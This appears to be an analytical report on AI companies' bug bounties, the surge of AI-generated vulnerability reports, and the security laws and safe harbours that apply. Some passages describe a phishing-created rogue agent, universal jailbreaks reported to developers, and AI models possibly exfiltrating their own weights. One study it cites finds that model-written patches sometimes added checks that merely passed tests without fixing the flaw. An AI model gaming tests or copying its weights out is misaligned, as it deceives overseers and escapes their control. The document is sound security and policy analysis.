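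We can't fairly conclude much from the contrast with Hacktron's 14 hours. Hacktron had shown OpenAI that outsiders had got into its own code, and it had friends on the staff to alert. The Codex flaw put customers' code at risk and may have been harder to repair. But customers have reason to want OpenAI to treat reports of risks to their code as urgently as reports of break-ins to its own.

Zenity Labs, a research group that studies the security of AI agents, found a third OpenAI flaw. One click on a phishing link could create an agent inside the victim's organisation that the attacker controlled and that had a real employee's access. The Hacker News (2026) reports that OpenAI had dealt with the flaw by 8 June 2026, after Zenity reported it privately. The public learned of it in late July.

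Some discoveries come from people who weren't looking for a flaw. Adam Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, was using ChatGPT normally when it gave him detailed information that hadn't come from his account or uploads. According to *URGENT*, an account of the case on Bugcrowd, the report received the highest severity rating and earned $2,000. A chatbot can invent a convincing personal record, so an outsider who saw only the reply couldn't be sure it described a real person. The rating and payment suggest the information wasn't invented, but OpenAI would have had to check its own records to know.

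| Flaw | Found by | How they reported it | Repair | Known bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI login, via the forum | Hacktron | Bugcrowd, and friends at OpenAI | About 14 hours | $6,500 |
| DeepSeek's open database | Wiz | Emails and LinkedIn messages | About half an hour | None |
| Access to private Base44 apps | Wiz | Directly to the company | Within a day | None |
| Codex's GitHub tokens | BeyondTrust | Privately to OpenAI | 51 days | None |
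| Rogue agents in ChatGPT workspaces | Zenity Labs | Privately to OpenAI | By 8 June 2026 | None |
| Another person's data in ChatGPT | Adam Uzonyi | Bugcrowd | Resolved | $2,000 |

Security companies found five of the six flaws. They pay their researchers a salary and attract customers by publishing what they find, so a bounty of a few thousand dollars matters little to them. They probably care more about having a working address to send reports to and getting a prompt reply.

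Public cases overstate the share of serious discoveries that come from security companies, so they don't show that bounties rarely lead to such discoveries. Security companies profit from their discoveries by publishing them, while a freelance researcher who earns $5,000 for a similar flaw may have to keep quiet or may not bother to write about it. Public cases also come mainly from companies that fixed the flaw, since researchers normally wait for a fix before they publish.

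### What a bounty costs per flaw

Collections of cases can't show whether a bounty is a good use of money. The evidence on that comes from studies of ordinary software, most of which predate today's AI companies.

The best-known comparison of bug bounties with hired staff is *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner. They examined three years of bug records and security notices for the web browsers Chrome and Firefox. Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. The bounties accounted for 28% of the security flaws that Google fixed and announced in Chrome in that period, and 24% of those that Mozilla fixed and announced in Firefox.

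Chrome's bounty programme paid about $1,160 per flaw on average, and Firefox's paid about $3,000. Each programme cost roughly as much as employing one more person on the browser's security team. A person who cost $150,000 a year including overheads would have to find about 130 flaws a year to match Chrome's cost per flaw, or 50 to match Firefox's, and few people could keep that up for three years.

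The comparison leaves out the cost of reading reports, which can exceed the rewards. If each valid Chrome report, and the bad ones that come with it, took another $1,000 of staff time to handle, the employee would need to find only about 70 flaws a year. An employee can also prevent flaws, for example by helping to design a safer login system. The study gives good reason to add a bounty to a security team, but little reason to replace the team with one.

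Walshe and Simpson (2020) reached a similar conclusion about cost in a later study of programmes on HackerOne. They estimated that running an average programme for a year costs less than hiring two more software engineers.

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023), again looking at Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, found that outsiders and the browser makers' own teams tended to find different kinds of flaw. Paying outsiders may therefore also uncover flaws that a company's own staff would miss. A company that compares only the cost per flaw would overlook this benefit, because an expensive report of a flaw its staff would never have noticed may be worth more than several cheap reports of flaws they were about to find.

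These results probably make AI companies' bounties look better than they are. Most of the code of both browsers is public, so a researcher can run a copy at home and attack it freely without touching anyone else's data. Outsiders can't do this with OpenAI's login system or Anthropic's training clusters. In the Hacktron case, the team found the image flaw in a public copy of Discourse on its own machines, but could confirm the login flaw only by testing OpenAI's live service.

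### Why older programmes find less

Bug bounties tend to produce the most reports when they are new. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that reports came in a burst after launch and then declined. A researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme fell faster than the reward for it rose. Researchers therefore had a financial incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where the easy flaws had not yet been found.

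According to the study, a company gains more from attracting new people than from urging the same ones to keep looking, because each person finds a few flaws and then stops finding more.

Sridhar and Ng (2021) also used HackerOne data in *Hacking for good* and found that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they age. They estimated that, for a typical programme, a 1% increase in rewards brought only 0.1% to 0.2% more valid reports. At that rate, doubling the rewards would increase valid reports by about 7% to 15%.

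OpenAI more than quadrupled the midpoints of its main reward ranges in November 2026. If the same relationship held there, OpenAI could expect about 15% to 32% more valid reports. The effect may be larger, because the estimate comes from ordinary programmes, where many reports concern minor flaws that people find for practice or reputation. A flaw like the one Hacktron found can take a team weeks to find, and a team that has to pay wages is likely to care more about the reward. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that a large increase in rewards will improve security by a similar proportion.

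AI companies have an advantage over the firms in these studies because they constantly release new products. Each new feature brings new code and mistakes, so it can attract researchers almost as a new programme would. OpenAI deliberately uses this effect by offering a bonus for flaws in recent features. But researchers may shift their attention away from older systems, such as a login service that everything else relies on.

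### Flaws that nobody reported

The browser studies could compare bounty reports with the flaws that staff found because browser makers publish detailed records of both. AI companies publish very little of this information, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for them.

Even full records would leave out flaws that nobody reported. Some are still undiscovered. Others are known to criminals or intelligence services, which have good reason to keep them secret. The second group is much worse for customers, but a company's bounty statistics give them no way to tell the two apart.

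A bounty makes it more likely that an honest researcher finds a flaw before an attacker does. Suppose that honest researchers would find a certain flaw an average of once a year, and attackers once every five years (both rates are invented). The chance that an attacker finds it first is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. If quadrupling the rewards increased honest discoveries by the 15% to 32% implied by Sridhar and Ng, that chance would fall to between 13% and 15%. This improvement is small, and no company can calculate its own figures without knowing how often attackers succeed.

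Companies also can't assume they would notice an attacker. After the OpenAI break-in, Hacktron tested the same image flaw on many other companies' products, uploading thousands of images and repeatedly crashing the software that processed them. Cornelißen says that, as far as Hacktron knows, only Shopify noticed. Some of the other companies may have seen the crashes and said nothing, but an attacker who needed only one successful upload would have been even harder to spot.

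Researchers can partly estimate what is missing by counting duplicate reports, and by searching old records after each serious report for signs that someone had already exploited the flaw.

Only the companies can do either of these things, because only they hold the reports and the login records. In the Hacktron case, OpenAI could tell the public how long the path from the forum to its employees' accounts had been open and whether anyone else had used it before 25 July.

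## What happens to bug bounties when AI does the searching?

AI has made it easy to search for software flaws and write up the results. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models found under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Checking and repairing flaws still takes people's time, and several bounty programmes closed, paused or changed their rules in 2026 because they couldn't keep up.

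Some of the extra reports are false alarms, which a company can try to filter out, but others describe real flaws that it has to repair.

### What happened at curl

The clearest record comes from curl, a free data-transfer program that runs in phones, cars, televisions and online services. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still helps to lead it, has described the reports it receives in unusual detail on his blog, in *The pressure* and earlier posts.

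Curl opened its bounty in April 2019. By the time it closed, researchers had earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. That is at least $1,150 per flaw, close to the average Google paid for flaws in Chrome.

The trouble began in the second half of 2024 and became much worse in 2025, as people sent in reports that AI had written or misled them into writing. The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Curl's volunteers and staff therefore had to read at least twenty reports for each real flaw, up from about seven. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours shortly before Stenberg announced the closure.

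Curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports on 31 January 2026. The project wanted to stop people inventing flaws in the hope of a payment, an incentive it now describes in its documentation, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. It wasn't trying to save the reward money, which came from an outside fund, the Internet Bug Bounty.

Reports fell sharply after curl stopped paying rewards. But curl moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to ending the rewards. It returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

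Then the number of reports rose again, and this time most of them were good. Stenberg dates the change to around March 2026. Before the middle of the year, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Halfway through one release cycle, the project had confirmed a record twelve vulnerabilities. None of the vulnerabilities found in recent years was rated above medium severity, but for each one the project had to write a patch, find when the mistake entered the code, and publish a notice. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever and thought he might soon have to cut back.

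Ending the bounty could not have prevented this second wave, because nobody was being paid for these reports. Curl has changed its rules again. Since 26 October, it has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities only as public posts, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*. Public reports are less work to handle, but an attacker can read them before curl has a fix.

Curl may not be typical. HackerOne compared it with other open-source projects that pay bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, over the year before the closure. The other projects' report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply, and Stenberg doesn't know why.

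### Other programmes

False reports kept coming after good ones began to arrive. In March 2026, Google warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some about bugs that didn't exist. In October it stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The pause lasts until the end of the year, and Google plans an update in early 2027, according to BriefTea's *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*. Google's bounty for its AI products is a separate programme.

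| Programme | When in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| curl | January | Stopped paying rewards |
| Anthropic | May | Closed its unpaid programme to new reports and sent researchers to a paid one |
| Google, open-source software | October | Stopped accepting reports of product flaws |
| curl | October | Took less serious reports only in public |
| OpenAI | November | Raised rewards and paid bonuses for good reports |

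AI-generated reports were also behind GitHub's decision to split its bounty.

The AI developers in the table have kept paying bounties. They can afford more triage staff than curl can, and they have their own models to help read reports. They may also receive fewer machine-written reports per product, because much of their code is private. Anyone can give a model curl's source code and ask it to find flaws, but a researcher has to test ChatGPT's login system on the live service. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes enough about its incoming reports for outsiders to check whether it receives fewer.

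### When reports arrive faster than staff can read them

Suppose a company receives 200 reports a week and its staff can check 120, so the backlog grows by 80 a week. After ten weeks, 800 reports are waiting, and a new one will wait nearly seven weeks to be opened (800/120). After half a year, the wait is about four months.

If 20 of the 200 reports describe real flaws, staff who read them in order of arrival will confirm about 12 a week and leave the other eight in the backlog. The company may then look secure to outsiders because nobody has read those eight.

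The table shows how four possible rules might change this. All the effects are invented, and each rule is applied alone.

| Rule | False reports left | Real reports left | Weekly change in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 20 | +80 |
| A model screens reports before staff do | 72 | 19 | −29 |
| Every report needs a working proof of concept | 90 | 17 | −13 |
| Researchers pay a fee for each report | 54 | 16 | −50 |
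| Only researchers with a good record may report | 36 | 12 | −72 |

Automated screening does well here, but it rejects one valid report a week, and the company may never learn which one. People who report an unusual attack or write poor English are the most likely to have a valid report rejected, if the model wrongly treats either as a sign of a bad report.

Requiring a proof of concept filters out bad reports and saves staff time. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, says that a report with a real exploit is almost a finished job for an engineer, who can verify it immediately (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*). Anthropic already requires a working proof in its own bounty. The requirement excludes people who have good reason to suspect a flaw but could prove it only by opening a stranger's files. It will also filter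 out fewer bad reports as models get better at writing exploits.

A submission fee makes bad reports unprofitable. With a $500 reward and a $20 fee, someone who sends machine-written reports with a 1% chance of being right would expect to earn $5 in rewards per report, and so lose $15 on each after the fee. A careful researcher with a 50% chance would still expect to make $230. But a fee also turns away people who can't easily pay across borders, and people who found a flaw by accident and want nothing for it. Stenberg rejected the idea for curl partly for this reason, and partly because refunds and disputed payments would create more work.

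A reputation rule shrinks the backlog fastest, but it shuts out every newcomer. In the example, only 12 real reports a week get through. Staff confirmed the same number with no rule, but now they do it without delay. The rule also conflicts with the finding by Maillart and colleagues that bounty programmes gain most from attracting new people.

None of these rules speeds up repairs. Suppose the company's engineers can fix 15 flaws a week. They can keep up while triage staff confirm 12 a week, but if automated screening raises that to 19, the engineers' backlog will grow by four flaws a week. The backlog has then moved from the triage staff to the engineers, though the company is still better off because it can fix the most dangerous flaws first.

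### Anthropic's list of unfixed flaws

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to use its strongest models to find flaws in important software. It gives partner companies access to the models. It also scans open-source projects itself, reports what it finds to the people who maintain them, and keeps a public ledger of those findings.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, reviewed the ledger in November and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them.

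Anthropic's own figure, 629 fixed out of 5,087, is about three times VulnCheck's. Cornelißen explains that Anthropic counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counted only the ledger entries with the status "fixed".

The difference also affects the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports just 15 new fixes between early September and early November. Anthropic's broader count rose by 208 between the two reviews, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so repairs were slow but continuing.

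VulnCheck also treats the 1,654 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic delayed, which seems to be a misreading. In Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), "duplicate" means that two of Anthropic's own findings were the same bug.

Even Anthropic's figures show a growing backlog. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97. Over the next 23 weeks, it reported about 149 more a week, while they fixed about 23. Recent reports and false alarms probably account for some of the gap, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check.

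The share of reports that are false alarms seems to depend heavily on the project. Professional testers checked 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner and judged only one invalid, although 11 duplicated known issues or other findings. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) says that the maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing programs, received 372 reports and spotted no false ones. The curl project had published 34 reports from the scanner by early November. It had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and rated six as low severity, and it was still assessing the other nine.

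Curl's code has had decades of review, so there may be fewer real flaws left to find. Maintainers also disagree with Anthropic's models about which flaws are serious. Garrity found that, among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. A model that marks nearly all flaws as urgent gives a maintainer with 372 reports little help in deciding which to fix first.

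VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. This is some evidence that most of the flaws weren't urgent, but the number would also be low if they were found early enough to be fixed before anyone exploited them.

AI companies have a direct interest in these repairs because their products contain a lot of open-source code. The researchers who reached OpenAI's internal code through its user forum exploited a flaw in an image library. A fix existed, but it had not yet reached the forum's operating system.

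Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested whether AI can also write the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, they gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 six complex, high-impact flaws to patch. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests without removing the cause. The sample was small and the flaws were hard, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. But maintainers still have to read AI-written patches carefully, which takes up some of the time the patches were supposed to save.

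### How the AI developers have responded

OpenAI proposed a five-stage plan in October 2026 for critical flaws in widely used software, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, summarises:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use AI models to look for ways around the fix and for similar flaws.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare get early notice. A distributor, for example, may have to adapt the fix for an older version.
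3. The people handling the flaw bring in governments.
4. Maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. Once the fix is public, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

The plan grew out of two months of work on flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif had found one flaw with an OpenAI model, and Wiz had independently found the same flaw and one other. If two honest teams can find the same flaw at about the same time, an attacker may well be able to find it too, so keeping it private for long is risky.

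Early notice also risks a leak. If each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking the flaw (an invented figure), telling ten would give about a 10% chance of a leak, and telling fifty would give about 40%. OpenAI would let the maintainers decide who hears first, based on whom an organisation protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. It has asked for advice on how to weigh early notice against the risk of leaks and on how long the private period should last.

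The plan might have helped with the image library by giving the makers of Debian, the forum's operating system, early notice so they could prepare a fix sooner. But somebody would first have had to recognise the flaw as critical. The plan also requires too many people to be practical for thousands of ordinary flaws.

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, also launched in October, is meant to handle larger numbers of possible flaws. Anthropic had found more than 29,000 but had been able to review only about 6,000. Projects that join get the models' reports directly, with no human review. They can tell Anthropic what to test and how to rate severity, and can leave at any time. Pogorelec reports that unreviewed findings don't have to be published by a deadline.

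This gets reports to maintainers sooner, but it also leaves them to do the checking that Anthropic's contractors used to do. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* states that the service is for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. The limit is sensible because an overwhelmed project would only fall further behind, but it also means that the projects with the least spare time benefit least.

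OpenAI pays researchers a bonus for high-quality reports, which encourages them to do some of the checking themselves. The bonus will work best if staff reward a reliable demonstration of the flaw more than clear writing, because AI models can now write a clear report of a flaw that doesn't exist.

OpenAI also searches its own systems for flaws, and its project with the security firm Cathedral is part of OpenAI's next internal "security sprint". A sprint team can look at private code and at systems that OpenAI would never open to strangers through a public bounty, and no one has to sort through hundreds of bad reports to get to the team's findings.

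### Do companies still need outsiders?

Paying bounty hunters may seem wasteful if a company can run the same models itself. The company also has its own source code and records, and an AI developer may have a stronger model than any it has released. Some large companies already seem to be finding far more flaws with AI. According to Anthropic, a Palo Alto Networks release included over five times as many patches as usual after the company joined Glasswing, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster. Anthropic sells the models, so it has a reason to choose flattering examples.

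When a company searches more for its own flaws, bounties also become less attractive to outside researchers, because more of their reports will be duplicates. Some skilled researchers will stop looking, and the company will miss the unusual flaws they might have reported, as well as the ordinary ones it can now find itself.

The experience of radare2 is a reason not to rely on one search. Early in 2026, its maintainer used an OpenAI security tool and fixed everything it found. Months later, Anthropic's scanner reported 372 more flaws. Part of the difference may be due to better models in general, but different models, with different instructions and testing tools, probably also miss different things. This fits the browser study by Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, in which outsiders and staff tended to find different kinds of flaw.

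How much outsiders add depends on how differently they search from the company. Suppose a product has 100 flaws and the company's own search finds 90. If outsiders find 20 of the 100 at random, only about two will be new to the company. If they use different methods and look in places the company ignored, they could find all ten flaws the company missed.

OpenAI's user forum is one such place. Claude did much of the technical work of breaking into it, but people chose the target. An internal search of OpenAI's code might have found the login flaw, but it would have missed the flaw in the forum's image library unless someone had thought to include the forum.

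Companies can use AI to scan their own code for ordinary mistakes before release, so open bounties will probably lose much of their value for finding them. Bounties will probably keep more of their value for flaws that involve several companies' systems or depend on an assumption nobody inside the company has questioned. It would make sense for companies to pay less for reports of ordinary coding mistakes and more for reports of these other flaws, even if the total number of valid reports falls.

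Customers also have a reason to want bounties to survive. If a company says it searched its own systems with its best model and fixed everything, customers have to take its word. A bounty gives outsiders permission to look for something the company missed.

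## What does the law require, and does it protect people who report flaws?

European law sets the strictest security duties for AI companies, but the most demanding apply only to developers of the most capable models. None of the rules in the table below requires a SOC 2 report, and only a voluntary European code calls for bug bounties. The law gives limited protection to people who report flaws. A researcher who tests a system without permission can still be sued or, less often, prosecuted. Her best protection is usually a promise from the company.

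| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Whom they bind | Would a SOC 2 report or a bounty satisfy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Neither would be enough alone |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Developers that sign it | A bounty matches one measure, and a SOC 2 report could support others |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties in force, most others from December 2027 | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | A bounty with published rules could meet the duty to have a disclosure policy |
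| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of very large models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Neither, though a developer could cite both |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Neither, though a developer could cite both |

### Europe's rules for the largest models

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models must test them adversarially, report serious incidents without undue delay, and maintain "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for each model and its physical infrastructure. The article doesn't define "adequate". It also doesn't require an outside audit, since the Act's *Recital 114* allows adversarial testing to be internal or independent.

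Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time to meet the Act's separate requirements for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The deadline for AI used in areas such as hiring and credit moved to December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The delay doesn't apply to Article 55.

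Developers can show that they comply with Article 55 by following a code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list. A developer that doesn't sign must still comply, but has to prove it some other way.

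The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, calls for each developer to name the attackers its security is meant to stop, which the SOC 2 criteria don't do. The list must include dishonest insiders and a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. That is roughly the threat RAND designed its security level SL3 to stop. The code also counts AI models as possible insiders, because a model might try to copy its own weights out of the company.

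Signatories promise to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, to encrypt the weights, and to check at least every six months who can reach them. An appendix lists ways to confirm that the defences work:

- independent outside security reviews, if the developer's own staff lack the expertise
- frequent red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's systems
- competitive bug bounties for systems that the public can reach
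- secure channels through which outsiders can report problems
- integrity tests of staff, software that detects intrusions, and a team that responds to them

The code requires developers to use reviews, red-teaming and bounties only "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". Developers may also replace any measure with another if they justify the change to the Commission.

A SOC 2 report could supply some of the evidence. If it covered the systems that store model weights, an auditor's tests of access reviews would help show that the six-monthly checks took place. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties fit the code better, because the appendix specifically calls for bounties. HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* describes how the company, which sells bounty services, urged the drafters to include them.

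Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. A flaw that a researcher reports before anyone exploits it would probably count only as a "near miss", which developers must mention only if it relates to an incident they are already reporting. Regulators may therefore never hear about the most useful bounty reports.

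It is also unclear how far Article 55 applies to models that a developer hasn't released. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, but signatories of the code promise to protect unreleased weights and to assess risks during development. If an incident starts in an internal test, as the break-in at Hugging Face did, whether Article 55 applies could depend on whether the Act covered the model at that point.

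### Software sold in Europe

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to far more companies. McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* says the Act covers "products with digital elements" on the EU market that connect to another device or a network, which includes much ordinary software. It probably covers a coding tool that people install, such as Claude Code, but probably not a chatbot that people use only through a website, like Pellworth's, because it generally covers an online service only as part of a product.

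Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. They report through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and described in its *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. A first warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. Manufacturers can't postpone these reports, according to the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, although the authority that receives a report may hold back from sharing it on narrow security grounds. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the duty covers products that were already on sale, and even those the manufacturer no longer supports.

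A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if a malicious actor has used it, so an ordinary bounty report doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline. From December 2027, manufacturers must also "put in place and enforce a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure", as *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure (CVD) policy* quotes the Act. This rule matters more to researchers, though the policy doesn't have to offer money. For the 36% of AI companies where Piao and colleagues found no channel for reporting flaws, the rule could be a bigger change than anything in the AI Act, if their products are covered.

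### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to describe how the company secures unreleased model weights and how it uses outside assessors, but the law doesn't require an outside audit.

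This works somewhat like SOC 2, because the company writes the promises that others will hold it to. Unlike with SOC 2, anyone can read these promises, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and members of the public can report them too. The theft of a model's weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. Europe's code has no such condition. That makes more sense for security, because the weights may circulate for months before anyone is hurt.

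New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. After amendments, it largely follows SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

### Testing without permission

Suppose Pellworth had no bounty, and a researcher changed one digit in a web address and saw a neighbour's lease. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has. The researcher could argue that Pellworth had put the page on the open internet, and Pellworth could reply that it never gave her permission to read that lease.

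In a similar American case in 2010, two men changed identification numbers in web addresses to collect about 114,000 iPad owners' email addresses from the phone company AT&T, and passed them to a news site. A jury convicted one of the men, Andrew Auernheimer, and the judge sentenced him to 41 months in prison. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, so the court didn't decide whether changing the numbers was a crime. A researcher who stops at one lease and reports it is in a much better position, but she still faces that uncertainty.

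American law has since become safer for researchers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by misusing information they are entitled to access. A year later, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But that is only a policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. To sue under the Act, a company generally needs losses of at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion. An engineer who costs $80 an hour would reach that total after about 63 hours of investigating.

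Copyright law can also apply, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans breaking digital locks that protect copyrighted works, including software. The US government grants exemptions every three years, and one covers good-faith security research. In 2024 it refused a proposed exemption for studying bias and other harmful behaviour in AI models. The Copyright Office's main reason was that researchers' difficulties came mostly from account bans and terms of service, which an exemption wouldn't remove. It is doubtful whether talking a chatbot out of a refusal breaks a digital lock, but extracting part of a model or its hidden code is legally riskier.

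For most people who test chatbots, trouble is most likely to come from the terms of service. A company that thinks a user has broken them can close the account without going to court. Losing the account may end a research project, especially if the researcher also needs it for her job.

### What a safe harbour can promise

A company's safe harbour protects testers best against computer-misuse claims over its own systems. Computer-misuse laws depend on authorisation, so a company that authorises a test in advance removes most of the case against the tester. It can also promise not to sue her for breaking its terms and not to suspend her account.

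A company can't give permission on behalf of anyone else, so OpenAI couldn't have waived Discourse's claims over the forum break-in. A company also can't bind prosecutors, though its permission would make a prosecution much harder, and it can't stop customers from suing over their exposed data. If the researcher lives abroad, her own country's law applies too.

Most safe harbours were written for ordinary software, so it was often unclear whether they covered tests of a model's behaviour. In early 2026, HackerOne offered its customers a separate safe harbour for AI research. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*, a company that adopts it signals that AI testing is authorised and protected, but only on AI systems the company owns or controls. Companies choose whether to adopt it, so researchers can't assume that every programme on HackerOne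 protects them.

The EU code protects some independent outside evaluators, and individual companies can't quietly change its terms. Signatories must give these evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing their findings. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or make threats.

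Signatories to the code also can't normally block publication for more than 30 business days, or about six weeks, whereas Anthropic can indefinitely withhold permission to publish under its biology bounty. The code allows a longer delay if publication would materially increase the risk, and a developer could reasonably argue that this applies to a jailbreak that helps people make biological weapons.

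The promise covers evaluators who receive access under the code. The developer can set criteria for choosing them, and the text doesn't clearly protect someone who starts testing without applying. The promise also doesn't apply if the developer shows that a model is no more dangerous than an earlier one it has already assessed.

Employees have other protections under SB 53, which bars large developers from punishing staff who report catastrophic risks, and under EU whistleblower law. The experts who led the drafting of the code's security chapter thought the EU's protections were too limited and asked the Commission for a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers. These laws rarely help freelance researchers, who have no employer to be protected from.

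### Dangerous answers are a separate problem

Testing for dangerous answers carries different risks from testing for security flaws. A researcher who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions uses her own account and reads only the replies to her own questions, so a hacking charge seems unlikely. But nearly all her requests break the developer's usage policy, while a careful search for security flaws may need only a few suspicious requests.

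Researchers who find jailbreaks also have fewer places to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that safe harbours may not protect these researchers, because the protection is part of companies' security programmes, which often exclude jailbreaks. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent xAI's safety address a universal jailbreak, with redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.

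Both authors have a stake in the subject. Barton-Cooper had reports ignored, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. But their complaint is easy to check because the exclusions are in the companies' public rules.

Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks has better disclosure terms than its biology bounty. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure from the US government after the dispute over Fable 5. That is plausible, but a leaked biology jailbreak may also do more lasting harm, so some difference is justified.

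Some outputs are illegal to possess. If an image model produces sexual images of children, a researcher who saves one as evidence or emails it to the developer may be committing a crime. No company can waive that law. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found that only one, the AI Incident Database, included guidance on such material in its reporting form. A tester who encounters these images should contact the authorities that handle them and leave the images out of any report to the developer.

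### One flaw, several developers

A prompt that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on others. The researcher Ruth Appel, quoted in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), attributes this to similarities in the models' training data or design. A website's owner can usually fix an ordinary flaw for everyone, but if a jailbreak works on five companies' models, each company has to fix its own. The first company to hear of the jailbreak may have little reason to tell its competitors.

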